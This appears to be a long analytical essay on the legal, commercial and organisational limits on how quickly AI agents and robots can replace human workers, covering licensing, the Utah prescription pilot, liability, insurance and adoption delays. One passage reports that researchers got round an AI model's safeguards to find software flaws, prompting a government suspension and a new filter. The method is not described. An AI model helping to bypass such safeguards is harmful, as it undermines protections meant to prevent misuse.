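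Firms also have less reason to delay adopting AI than to delay buying robots. A firm that rents AI can switch to a cheaper model when one appears, and the provider bears the loss on its ageing chips. Binder notes that AI already costs far less than people for transcription and routine translation. Its price for other work should keep falling unless the surge in demand that Citadel Securities describes interrupts the trend.

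Tighter financing would affect screen work mainly by limiting the supply of new chips. Owners will keep installed chips running, as they would an old factory machine, as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Even if a provider went bankrupt, its creditors would have good reason to sell the chips to someone who would use them. A crash could therefore stop new data centres from opening but still leave employers with all the agents that existing ones can run, perhaps at lower prices.

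## Licences, safety approval and liability

Cheap agents and robots will displace few people from work that the law reserves for humans, or from work where nobody will pay for the machines' mistakes. An assessment of whether a machine may do a job should start with the licensing law, court rule, safety standard, union contract or other provision that currently reserves the job for people. It should then establish how much of the job that provision covers, who could waive it, and who would owe compensation if the machine made a mistake.

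### Who has a licence

A licence is a government agency's permission to work in an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 21.6 percent of employed Americans held one in 2025 (*Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*), or about 35.3 million people.

| US occupations | Share of workers with a licence, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71% |
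| Legal | 60% |
| Education and libraries | 48% |
| Management | 18% |
| Construction and extraction | 16% |
| Transport and moving materials | 16% |
| Office and administrative support | 9% |
| Production | 9% |
| Preparing and serving food | 7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 6% |

Licences protect few people who work entirely on screens. Office and computing occupations employ about 23 million people, and more than 90 percent of them have no licence. More than 90 percent of factory and kitchen workers have none either. The survey counts people whose current job does not require the licence they hold, so the share who need one is probably somewhat lower than 21.6 percent.

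### The whole task or only the signature

Some licences reserve a whole task, such as operating on a patient, for a doctor or other licensed professional. Others reserve only the approval. An engineer's staff may draw up the plans for a bridge, but a licensed engineer has to sign them. A signature rule protects far fewer hours of human work, because one professional can approve the output of many machines. If a doctor needs five minutes to handle a request and one minute to check a machine's answer, the rule preserves only a fifth of the doctor's hours, assuming the number of requests stays the same. It would preserve half the hours only if checking took at least half as long as doing the work.

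An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from talking to clients as a therapist. AI may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, and it may handle appointments and bills. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law applies to services that companies offer as therapy, so people can still discuss their troubles with an ordinary chatbot, which could reduce some therapists' paid hours.

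Older laws often leave unclear whether a machine may do the work, because their drafters never considered machines. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature expressly includes it, and how thoroughly a pharmacist must check a renewal that AI has approved. Until a court or legislature settles such questions, a cautious company will act as if the law forbids using AI.

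### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing how far a state can relax such a rule. Strictly speaking, neither state nor federal law lets AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A 2024 Utah law created an office that can suspend particular rules for a company while the state gathers evidence, and the office signed an agreement with Doctronic on January 6, 2026.

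Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list has about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

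1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. A doctor reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them.
3. Doctors check only a random sample.

The company can move on only after it has demonstrated safety in the phase before.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and either the first doctor or a second one approved 97 percent. The AI referred the other 28 percent to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of these referrals too cautious. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review.

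These figures give a rough idea of how many decisions doctors would still make. According to Fierce Healthcare, doctors will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, which is less than the state's letter implies. If they check 10 percent of the AI's approvals and handle all its referrals, they would make about 35 decisions for every 100 requests. If Doctronic also adjusts the AI to approve the cases it was too cautious about, that would fall to about 27. Either way, doctors would lose well over half of this task, although renewals are only a small part of their working week.

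In July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors approve every renewal. Even with a willing regulator and a narrow task, that phase had lasted more than twice the three-month limit in the test for displacement within weeks.

The medical profession could not stop the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the programme. The state refused the next day. The board is only advisory, so the Department of Commerce could overrule it. The objections may still have had some effect, since the state later set up a joint working group with the board. Slides from the State of Utah list changes including outside checks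 on the data, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. However, outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, and the office did not yet have good evidence of benefits. By October, four companies had pilots and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

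### What lawyers still have to do

In the United States, only a licensed lawyer may represent someone else in court. Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases also requires a lawyer to sign each filing and certify that they made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI, but these two had not checked what it wrote.

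Only licensed lawyers may represent clients in court, while research and drafting mostly need only a lawyer's signature. About 40 percent of legal workers have no licence, and many of these are paralegals and assistants who prepare material for a lawyer to approve. The law protects their jobs much less than it protects the lawyer's. People may also represent themselves, so a tenant who uses a chatbot to help write to a landlord breaks no licensing rule, but a lawyer may lose an hour's paid work.

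### Robots that fall when they lose power

Most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor. If something goes wrong, the control system cuts the power and brakes hold the arm still. The main international standard for these machines, ISO 10218, also covers arms that work near people. An employer can use sensors to slow or stop the arm as someone approaches, or choose a low-force collaborative robot. Even then, the whole task has to be safe, because a low-force arm can still injure someone if it is holding a knife.

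A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the trade body MTA, no existing standard dealt with industrial robots that balance, even though some companies were already using them. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 does not fill this gap because it can cover a humanoid's arms but not the hazards of the robot moving about, as Akshay Chalana explained in a comment at The Robot Report.

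The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing the missing standard. The first part was still a committee draft in mid-2026, according to ISO. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a shop. It also leaves out the hazards of freezers, molten metal and places with special hygiene requirements. A second part will cover how to integrate the robots into particular workplaces. Novanta, a parts maker involved in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. In the rush that Denain and Rivière imagine, large numbers of orders for humanoids would have started arriving about half a year earlier.

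Humanoids are legal despite the lack of a standard. The United States has no workplace safety regulation specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect staff from recognised hazards. Employers that follow an accepted standard can more easily show that they met this duty. Without one, each employer has to make its own case that the robot is safe. The easiest way is to keep people away from it, which is hard in a kitchen or a hospital ward.

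Keeping robots apart from people also affects how many workers an employer replaces at once. Suppose three people assemble parts at one bench. If a humanoid cannot safely work beside them, the employer has to replace all three or none. The missing standard therefore probably delays the first replacements, but some of them may involve more workers at once.

### The dockworkers' contract

A union contract can keep machines out of a workplace even where the law allows them. Dockworkers from Maine to Texas went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract they ratified in February 2025 runs until September 30, 2030. It bars port employers from using fully automated equipment and lets them introduce semi-automated equipment only with job protections. If machines could do all the dockworkers' tasks at the end of 2027, the contract would protect those jobs for almost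 three more years.

The protection depends on the union's bargaining power, and contracts elsewhere are more permissive. Dockworkers on the US west coast, for example, agreed to automated terminals in 2008. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so few employers face a similar restriction. Wapping also shows that a company can defeat even a strong union if it prepares a replacement workforce first. A port employer would find this harder because it could not build a replacement site in secret.

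### Nineteen days without the newest models

Licences and contracts protect particular jobs, but a government order can also cut off an AI model for everyone who uses it, as a US order did in June 2026. Anthropic had released two models based on the same system on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that on June 12 the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for all customers.

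The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

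The 19 days are about a fifth of the three months in the test for displacement within weeks. Most employers could have used an older model, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. But if only the newest model could do an occupation's work, an employer that had dismissed its staff would have had no way to get that work done. A contract with a second provider might not have helped, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

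The government's authority to do this is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law. The government had not published the order when lawyers analysed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An earlier executive order, of June 2, stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework that followed is voluntary only in name. In October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which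 models it covered.

The episode is strong evidence that a state can stop the supply of a model within hours, but weaker evidence that it would do so to protect jobs, since the concern here was cyberattacks. The method works only while a company controls access to its model. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that could find the same flaws, came from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. A government can forbid the use of such a model, but nobody can switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

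### Who pays for a mistake

A waiver that lets AI do a job may still leave the AI's users fully liable for the results. In a second Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce says the state waived certain licensing penalties but did not waive liability or legal remedies if the AI harms a patient.

To win a **negligence** claim, an injured person has to show that someone owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused the harm. Employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence, and they are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming a machine. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about a discounted fare. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

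**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often even if the manufacturer was careful. In the United States, courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the technology is too complicated for the injured person to prove one. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by a robot could use it, but a business that loses money on an AI agent's bad forecast would have to rely on its contract or other law.

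**Professional responsibility** makes licensed workers answerable for their own judgement. A doctor or lawyer who approves a machine's mistake may have to compensate the patient or client and may lose the right to practise. Professionals therefore have a strong reason to check the machine's work carefully, which takes up some of the time it saves.

An employer can estimate whether human checks are worth their cost. Suppose a review costs $10 and a serious mistake leads to a $500,000 claim. If dropping the reviews causes one extra serious mistake in 100,000 cases, it adds an average of $5 in claims per case, so the employer saves $5 per case. If it causes one in 20,000, it adds $25, and the reviews are worth keeping. The estimate depends on the rate of extra mistakes, so a machine that makes some errors can still reduce an employer's liability if the person it replaces made more.

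Liability can push employers towards machines. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners had fitted them, but the court said that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. If AI becomes clearly better than doctors at spotting a disease, a hospital that does not use it could lose a case on the same reasoning.

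Courts have rarely applied these principles to AI in medicine. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello says judges have not settled who is liable, mostly because few patients have brought such claims. She considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk but warns that the programme could expand beyond what people first agreed to.

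### Why insurers worry about shared mistakes

Insurance works best when many customers face similar risks but rarely have accidents at the same time. If 10,000 clinics each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim, and their mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. In most years there will be between 80 and 120 claims. An annual premium slightly above $10,000 per clinic covers the cost.

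Now suppose that all the clinics use the same AI model, and that once in a hundred years a faulty update causes a claim at every one of them. Claims still average $100 million a year, but in the bad year they total $10 billion, a hundred times that year's premiums. The insurer may therefore refuse to cover the clinics, even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people on average.

Some insurers have begun to protect themselves against AI liability. In 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

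An insurance exclusion can stop a firm from using AI even when no law forbids it. A cleaning company may need proof of insurance to work in a hospital, and a lender may require cover before financing a robot. If no insurer will cover the robot, the company has to keep its human cleaners or give up the contract. A very large firm can set aside its own money for claims, so a lack of insurance holds back small employers more than large ones.

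Insurers can also make AI easier to use by covering a narrow, well-tested task. Doctronic says it has the first malpractice policy of its kind for its AI. The system's list of permitted drugs and rules for referring patients to a doctor presumably made the risk easier to price. An agent that could do anything a doctor does would be much harder to insure.

### How quickly the limits can change

| Limit | Kind | How long change has taken |
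|---|---|---|
| Only licensed people renew prescriptions (Utah) | Statute and licensing rules, temporarily waived | About 2 years from the waiver law to the first pilot, then at least 7 months of full review |
| AI may not act as a therapist (Illinois) | Statute | Less than a year to pass |
| A lawyer signs federal court filings | Court rule | In force since 1938 |
| Safety of industrial robots | Voluntary standard | 14 years between the last two editions |
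| Safety of robots that balance | Voluntary standard, unfinished | 3 years planned |
| No fully automated equipment at east-coast ports | Private contract | Fixed until September 2030, unless both sides agree to change it |
| Access to the newest AI models | Government order | Hours to impose, 18 days to lift |
| Manufacturers' liability for software (EU) | Statute | About 4 years from proposal to application |
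| Insurers' AI exclusions | Commercial practice | Can change when a policy comes up for renewal, usually once a year |

Many other human checks on machines exist only by custom. A manager may approve every letter to a customer because the firm has always worked that way, and can stop in an afternoon. Forecasters should therefore assume a shorter delay for customary checks than for those required by statute.

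Governments can quickly waive even statutory limits in an emergency. On March 17, 2020, six days after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, the US government extended Medicare coverage of video appointments, previously limited mainly to rural areas, to patients across the country. Medicare is the public health insurance for older people. Congress later extended the arrangement several times. These waivers changed how licensed clinicians could work, so they are only partial evidence that a government would let machines replace licensed workers as quickly, though a severe shortage of doctors or soldiers might persuade it to.

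Binder argues that a ban on robots could not last, partly because work would move to places with looser rules. Doctronic's choice of Utah supports this to some extent. The company chose the state partly because its waiver programme was the most mature, and has since talked to regulators in Arizona. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists similar programmes in Texas, Arizona and Delaware. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years.

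How easily work can move depends on what it produces. A company can make furniture with robots in one state and sell it in another, or send its bookkeeping to AI agents abroad. But a state generally regulates the care of patients within its borders, wherever the doctor or the computer is. A clinic in Utah cannot avoid Illinois's therapy law by treating people in Chicago online. Binder's argument is therefore strongest for factories and back offices, and weakest for care, teaching and other services that people receive where they live.

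Accidents tend to slow adoption, as they have with driverless taxis, and regulators can impose a ban much faster than they lift it. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the United States grounded the aircraft within three days and did not let it carry passengers again for 20 months. If most employers in an occupation relied on the same AI model, a serious fault could likewise stop work at all of them at once, and some of the people they had dismissed might return to work before the model was back in use.

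## How long organisations take to hand work over

A company that decided today to let AI process its suppliers' invoices would probably still employ most of its invoice clerks several months from now. No law prevents the change, but the company would first have to fit the AI into its records, checks and routines.

### One job, from trial to replacement

A company with 100 invoice clerks would begin by choosing which tasks to hand over to AI. A clerk matches each invoice to an order, asks about differences, approves the payment and sometimes persuades an angry supplier to keep delivering. An AI agent may do only some of these tasks well. Many employers have not got this far. In August 2026, only 26 percent of US employees said that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

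The company then connects the agent to its orders, supplier records and payment system, and limits what the agent can do there. This can be slow, judging by earlier business software. In Panorama Consulting's surveys from the 2010s, companies typically took about a year and a half to install an enterprise resource planning system, which runs orders, stock and accounts from one database. Connecting an agent should take less time, because the agent can work with the company's existing databases.

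The organisation then runs a trial, which has to be longer if serious mistakes are rare. Suppose clerks make one serious mistake in 1,000 invoices. An agent with the same error rate would process 3,000 invoices without a serious mistake only about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so if the agent does this, it is good evidence that its error rate is no higher than the clerks'. If each check takes ten minutes, five people can check all 3,000 in two and a half weeks. But some mistakes are discovered only months later, when a supplier complains or an auditor visits, and extra staff cannot shorten that wait.

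Many agents in use are still under this kind of supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 68 percent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that people did most of the evaluation for 74 percent. Models have since improved, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date. But developers named reliability as their biggest problem, and a better model still has to be tested.

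If the agent passes and can do 60 percent of each clerk's work, all 100 clerks still have the other 40 percent to do. Before 40 clerks can do all of the remaining work, managers have to combine it into full jobs, train the clerks who stay to handle only difficult cases, and decide when the agent must refer an invoice to a person.

Only then can the company cut posts. US law generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and the clerks' paid hours continue during that time. The notice period alone takes up two-thirds of the three months allowed in the test for displacement within weeks. Not replacing clerks who leave avoids dismissals but takes much longer. If a fifth of them leave each year, their number takes about four years to fall from 100 to 40.

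### Co-invention and early losses

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein used the term **co-invention** for the work a company does to adapt a general technology to its own business. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), they studied companies that replaced mainframes (large central computers) with networks of smaller machines. Companies with the most complicated systems often had the most to gain but were slow to switch, because they had the most software and procedures to rewrite.

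Co-invention explains why cheaper AI may not speed up adoption much. Suppose a company would pay $100,000 for AI and $900,000 to adapt its systems and retrain its staff. Halving the price of AI cuts the total cost by 5 percent, while halving the cost of adaptation cuts it by 45 percent. The benefits also take time. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt examined 527 large US firms and found that the gains associated with computers were up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one.

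Productivity may even fall at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied American factories using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. They report that productivity fell by 1.3 percentage points on average after factories adopted AI, and by far more once they corrected for differences between adopters and non-adopters. Stocks of half-finished goods also grew. Older factories lost the most productivity, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning established management practices. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived went on to grow faster.

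These factories also shed workers during the bad period, so people can lose their jobs to AI before it makes their employer more productive. The data cover industrial tools that predate today's agents. Agents should be easier to install than anything that changes a production line.

Payment records give a more recent measure of the delay. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched AI spending with headcount at 21,559 US firms that were customers of the payments company Ramp. Headcount rose, but only 6 to 12 months after adoption, according to Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*. Over the first two years, the firms that spent most on AI per employee had about 10 percent more staff than similar firms that had not yet adopted it.

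The adopters were already growing faster, and the comparison may not remove all of that difference. The heavy spenders also started at only about $30 per employee a month, which would buy less than two hours of a frontier agent's time at the prices Li and Bye's figures imply. The study is therefore good evidence on how long firms take to learn to use AI as a tool, but offers little evidence about firms that hand whole jobs to agents.

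### Using AI and replacing labour

Surveys of AI use produce very different figures because they count different things. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any function during the past two weeks. An office that drafted one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its call centre on AI agents. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the latest figure is 25.0 percent of US establishments.

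That figure is not comparable with figures from before November 2025, when the question covered only "producing goods or services". Since October 19, 2026, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, under an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). This change may also affect the answers.

Executives report much more use of AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But more than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years.

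Other surveys look more directly at the work itself. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses an Ipsos poll of 1,106 workers, who were asked whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a tracker that estimates hours as well as users. For McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people at organisations around the world about profits and staffing.

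| What the survey counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| US workers who used generative AI for their jobs | 45% | Nordqvist |
| Organisations where AI raised profits, worldwide | 37%, as in 2025 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| US workers who say AI has taken over a task once given to a person | 20% | Epoch AI |
| US employees who use AI daily | 16% | Gallup |
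| Organisations using AI where it reduced the workforce in the past year, worldwide | 14% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| US work hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% | Nordqvist |
| US work hours that generative AI saved | 2.2% | Nordqvist |
| US firms where AI reduced employment | 2% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |

The share of workers who use generative AI is about twenty times the share of hours it saves. In an office of 100 people each working 40 hours a week, a saving of 2.2 percent comes to 88 hours, or about two full-time jobs. But that saving is spread across the 45 people who use AI, so each gains about two hours. The office cannot dismiss anyone until managers reorganise the work into fewer jobs, and staff may use the time to do more work.

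The saving is growing slowly. It rose by a third, from 1.6 percent in early 2025 to 2.2 percent in early 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, 2026). If it kept growing by a third each year, it would reach 10 percent in about five more years, although agents that do whole tasks could change the trend.

Epoch AI's figure of one in five comes closest of these measures to showing replacement, but it counts a worker even if AI has taken over only one of the survey's ten tasks. For nine of the ten, fewer than 7 percent of the people who do the task leave all or nearly all of it to AI. About one in six tasks done with AI takes longer than before.

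AI's effect on jobs seems to depend on where in the firm it is used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to have cut staff if they used AI in many business functions and invested in changing their operations. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts after accounting for those two factors. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, and most of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few. This fits the invoice example, in which a company can cut posts only after it has reorganised the work. The survey's response rate was only about 10 percent, so the exact shares are less certain than its size (117,000 businesses) suggests.

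Managers misjudge how long it takes to hand work over to AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, more than twice the share that reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39 percent. Firms predict their use of AI much better. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of US businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by then, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. A firm can buy AI with one decision, but it can cut jobs only after going through all the earlier stages of the handover.

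### Agents that do the integration

Much of this delay could disappear if agents installed themselves. They could write the connections between systems, study years of invoices to work out the company's unwritten rules, and prepare the tests. Coding agents have already made custom software easier to build. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

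The next table shows how much time this might save the invoice company. The durations, in months, are rough assumptions, chosen so that the ordinary project takes as long as a typical resource planning system did.

| Stage | Ordinary project | Agents do most of the integration | Supervised agents already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Connecting systems | 6 | 1 | 0 |
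| Checking quality | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Redesigning the work | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Notice to staff | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 10 | 4 |

Agents save the most time on connecting systems and less on the later stages, which depend on mistakes coming to light and people agreeing to new jobs. Even a company that already has supervised agents would need four months to go through the stages one after another. It could finish in three by redesigning the work during the notice period, but it would then have to give notice before deciding which jobs would remain.

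### Buying finished work

A company can avoid some of the integration work by paying a supplier for results. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced an AI agent at 99 cents for each query it resolved. The supplier then earns nothing when the agent fails, so it has a strong reason to make the agent work. The supplier can also spread the cost of co-invention over many customers.

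Handing work to AI is easiest where a company buys that work from outsiders, because it has already described the task, decided what data to share and agreed how to judge the result. Kharazian and colleagues describe earlier research by Stevens on firms that spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT appeared. For every dollar these firms later cut from their freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. If AI did all the lost work, it did so at about 3 percent of the cost, but the firms probably also gave some of it to their own staff or stopped needing it.

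The payments company Klarna moved even faster. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. These are Klarna's own figures, and outside contractors had previously done much of that work. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna's experience shows that a firm can transfer most of a task within weeks, but it also shows why other firms might want a longer trial.

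### The people who have to agree

Citadel Securities (2026) makes the general objection that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." Even if AI can improve itself, the people who have to approve its use will not necessarily do so faster.

The finance director at the invoice company would take the blame for a failed payment run but receive little of the money saved, so they have reason to wait for evidence from other firms. The security team may refuse to give an agent access to bank details. Auditors will want a named person to answer for each payment. The clerks know which suppliers always send the wrong form, but have little reason to explain this to a system that may replace them.

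Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports the use of AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. But managers may be more supportive where AI already works well, so their support probably explains only part of the difference.

Most of these obstacles delay job losses more than they prevent them. Trust grows as other firms report good results, old emails can reveal much of what the clerks will not explain, and the company needs only a few people to take responsibility for the payments. McKinsey's consultants conclude that organisations' ability to absorb change increasingly limits adoption, though they earn money by helping organisations change.

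Radiology is a reason not to assume that the obstacles will soon disappear. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. In slides on the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan points out that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because radiologists are known to do anything better than AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. But licensing and liability also protect radiologists, so their experience is a weaker guide to the future of invoice clerks.

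### New firms without the old jobs

A new firm can avoid most of these problems. It has no clerks to persuade or old systems to connect, and it can design its work around agents from the start. But it displaces workers at other firms only when it wins those firms' customers.

Even very successful newcomers have needed years to take large numbers of customers from established firms. Uber began operating in New York in 2011 and overtook the city's yellow taxis in daily trips in 2017, helped by heavy spending to keep fares low. Amazon opened its online shop in 1995, but online sales by all retailers made up only about 16 percent of US retail sales in 2024. Both businesses have to move people or goods, so a firm that sells bookkeeping over the internet could grow faster.

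New firms with a combined 1 percent of a market would have to double their share 5.6 times to reach half of it. That would take almost six years if their share doubled every year, and about three and a half if it tripled. To get there in three months, they would have to double their share every 16 days. Business customers rarely switch suppliers that fast, because many have contracts to finish, and they have to check a new supplier's security and transfer their records.

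The growth of heavy AI users in Ramp's data is even slower. If firms with a fifth of an industry's staff grew by 10 percent over two years and took all the extra work from their rivals, the rivals would lose only 2.5 percent of their work. New firms may have more influence through the threat they pose than through the work they take. An established company that loses a few contracts to a much cheaper rival has a reason to speed up its own handover, and it can often buy the same AI.

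## Combining the limits into one estimate

If a robot's safety approval takes 9 months and its delivery takes 12, an employer can usually wait for both at once, so the total wait is 12 months rather than 21. A forecaster combining separate limits into one estimate therefore has to work out which steps can overlap.

### Which delays add up

Delays that must follow one another add up, but when delays run at the same time, only the longest counts. Suppose a warehouse orders robots. Delivery takes 12 months, safety approval takes 9 and planning the new jobs takes 4, and all three can start together. Installation then takes 2 months, during which the staff work out their 2 months' notice, so the total delay is 14 months.

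total = longest of (12, 9, 4) + longest of (2, 2) = 14 months

Adding all five delays would give 29 months, more than twice as long.

Delivery is the binding limit in this example, so halving the approval time doesn't shorten the total. Halving the delivery time to 6 months saves only 3 months, because approval then becomes the binding limit. Halving both reduces the total to 8 months. A forecaster who assumes that one limit will ease has to recalculate the total, since another limit may become binding and reduce the time saved.

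Employers have some control over which steps overlap. A firm that orders robots before a regulator approves them may end up with machines it cannot use. A more cautious firm would order only after approval and need 23 months, even though the robots and the law are the same.

Uncertainty makes overlapping delays longer than their averages suggest. Suppose three steps run side by side, and each is independently equally likely to take 6 or 12 months. Each averages 9 months, but there is a seven in eight chance that at least one takes 12 months, so the average wait for all three is more than 11 months.

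Chips and robots are measured as quantities, but a shortage of them causes a delay. That delay lasts until there are enough to replace half of an occupation's hours.

Moving from one employer to a whole occupation requires two more numbers. One is how long it takes until enough employers have started. The other is how many are enough, which depends on how much of each worker's time machines can take over:

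share of employers needed = 50% ÷ share of hours that machines take over

If machines take over 60 percent of an occupation's hours at each employer that adopts them, employers with 83 percent of the occupation's workforce must finish adopting them before half of its hours are gone. This assumes that the amount of work stays the same.

### Tasks that stay human

Some tasks may remain beyond machines for a long time, but Binder argues that this would slow growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before anyone ran short of workers. Binder expects engineers to have automated most of the remaining tasks by then.

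The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are much less optimistic about growth. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so the weakest ones limit total output. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, meaning that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. At that value, infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1 percent, since software is only 2 percent of the economy. Cognitive work is a third of the economy, and infinitely good machines for all of it would raise output by less than a fifth. With 95 percent of tasks automated, output would be about 3.6 times as large.

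Most of the gap between 3.6 and 20 comes from different assumptions about what the freed workers do. The formula keeps the amount of human work on the remaining tasks fixed, whereas Binder moves everyone into them. If 20 times as many people did those tasks equally well, the formula would give 20 × 3.6, or 72-fold growth. Binder gets a lower figure by assuming that each unit of output needs as much of the human task as before. The disagreement is therefore partly about retraining. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may stay human include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class, and a laid-off accountant could not quickly take over either job.

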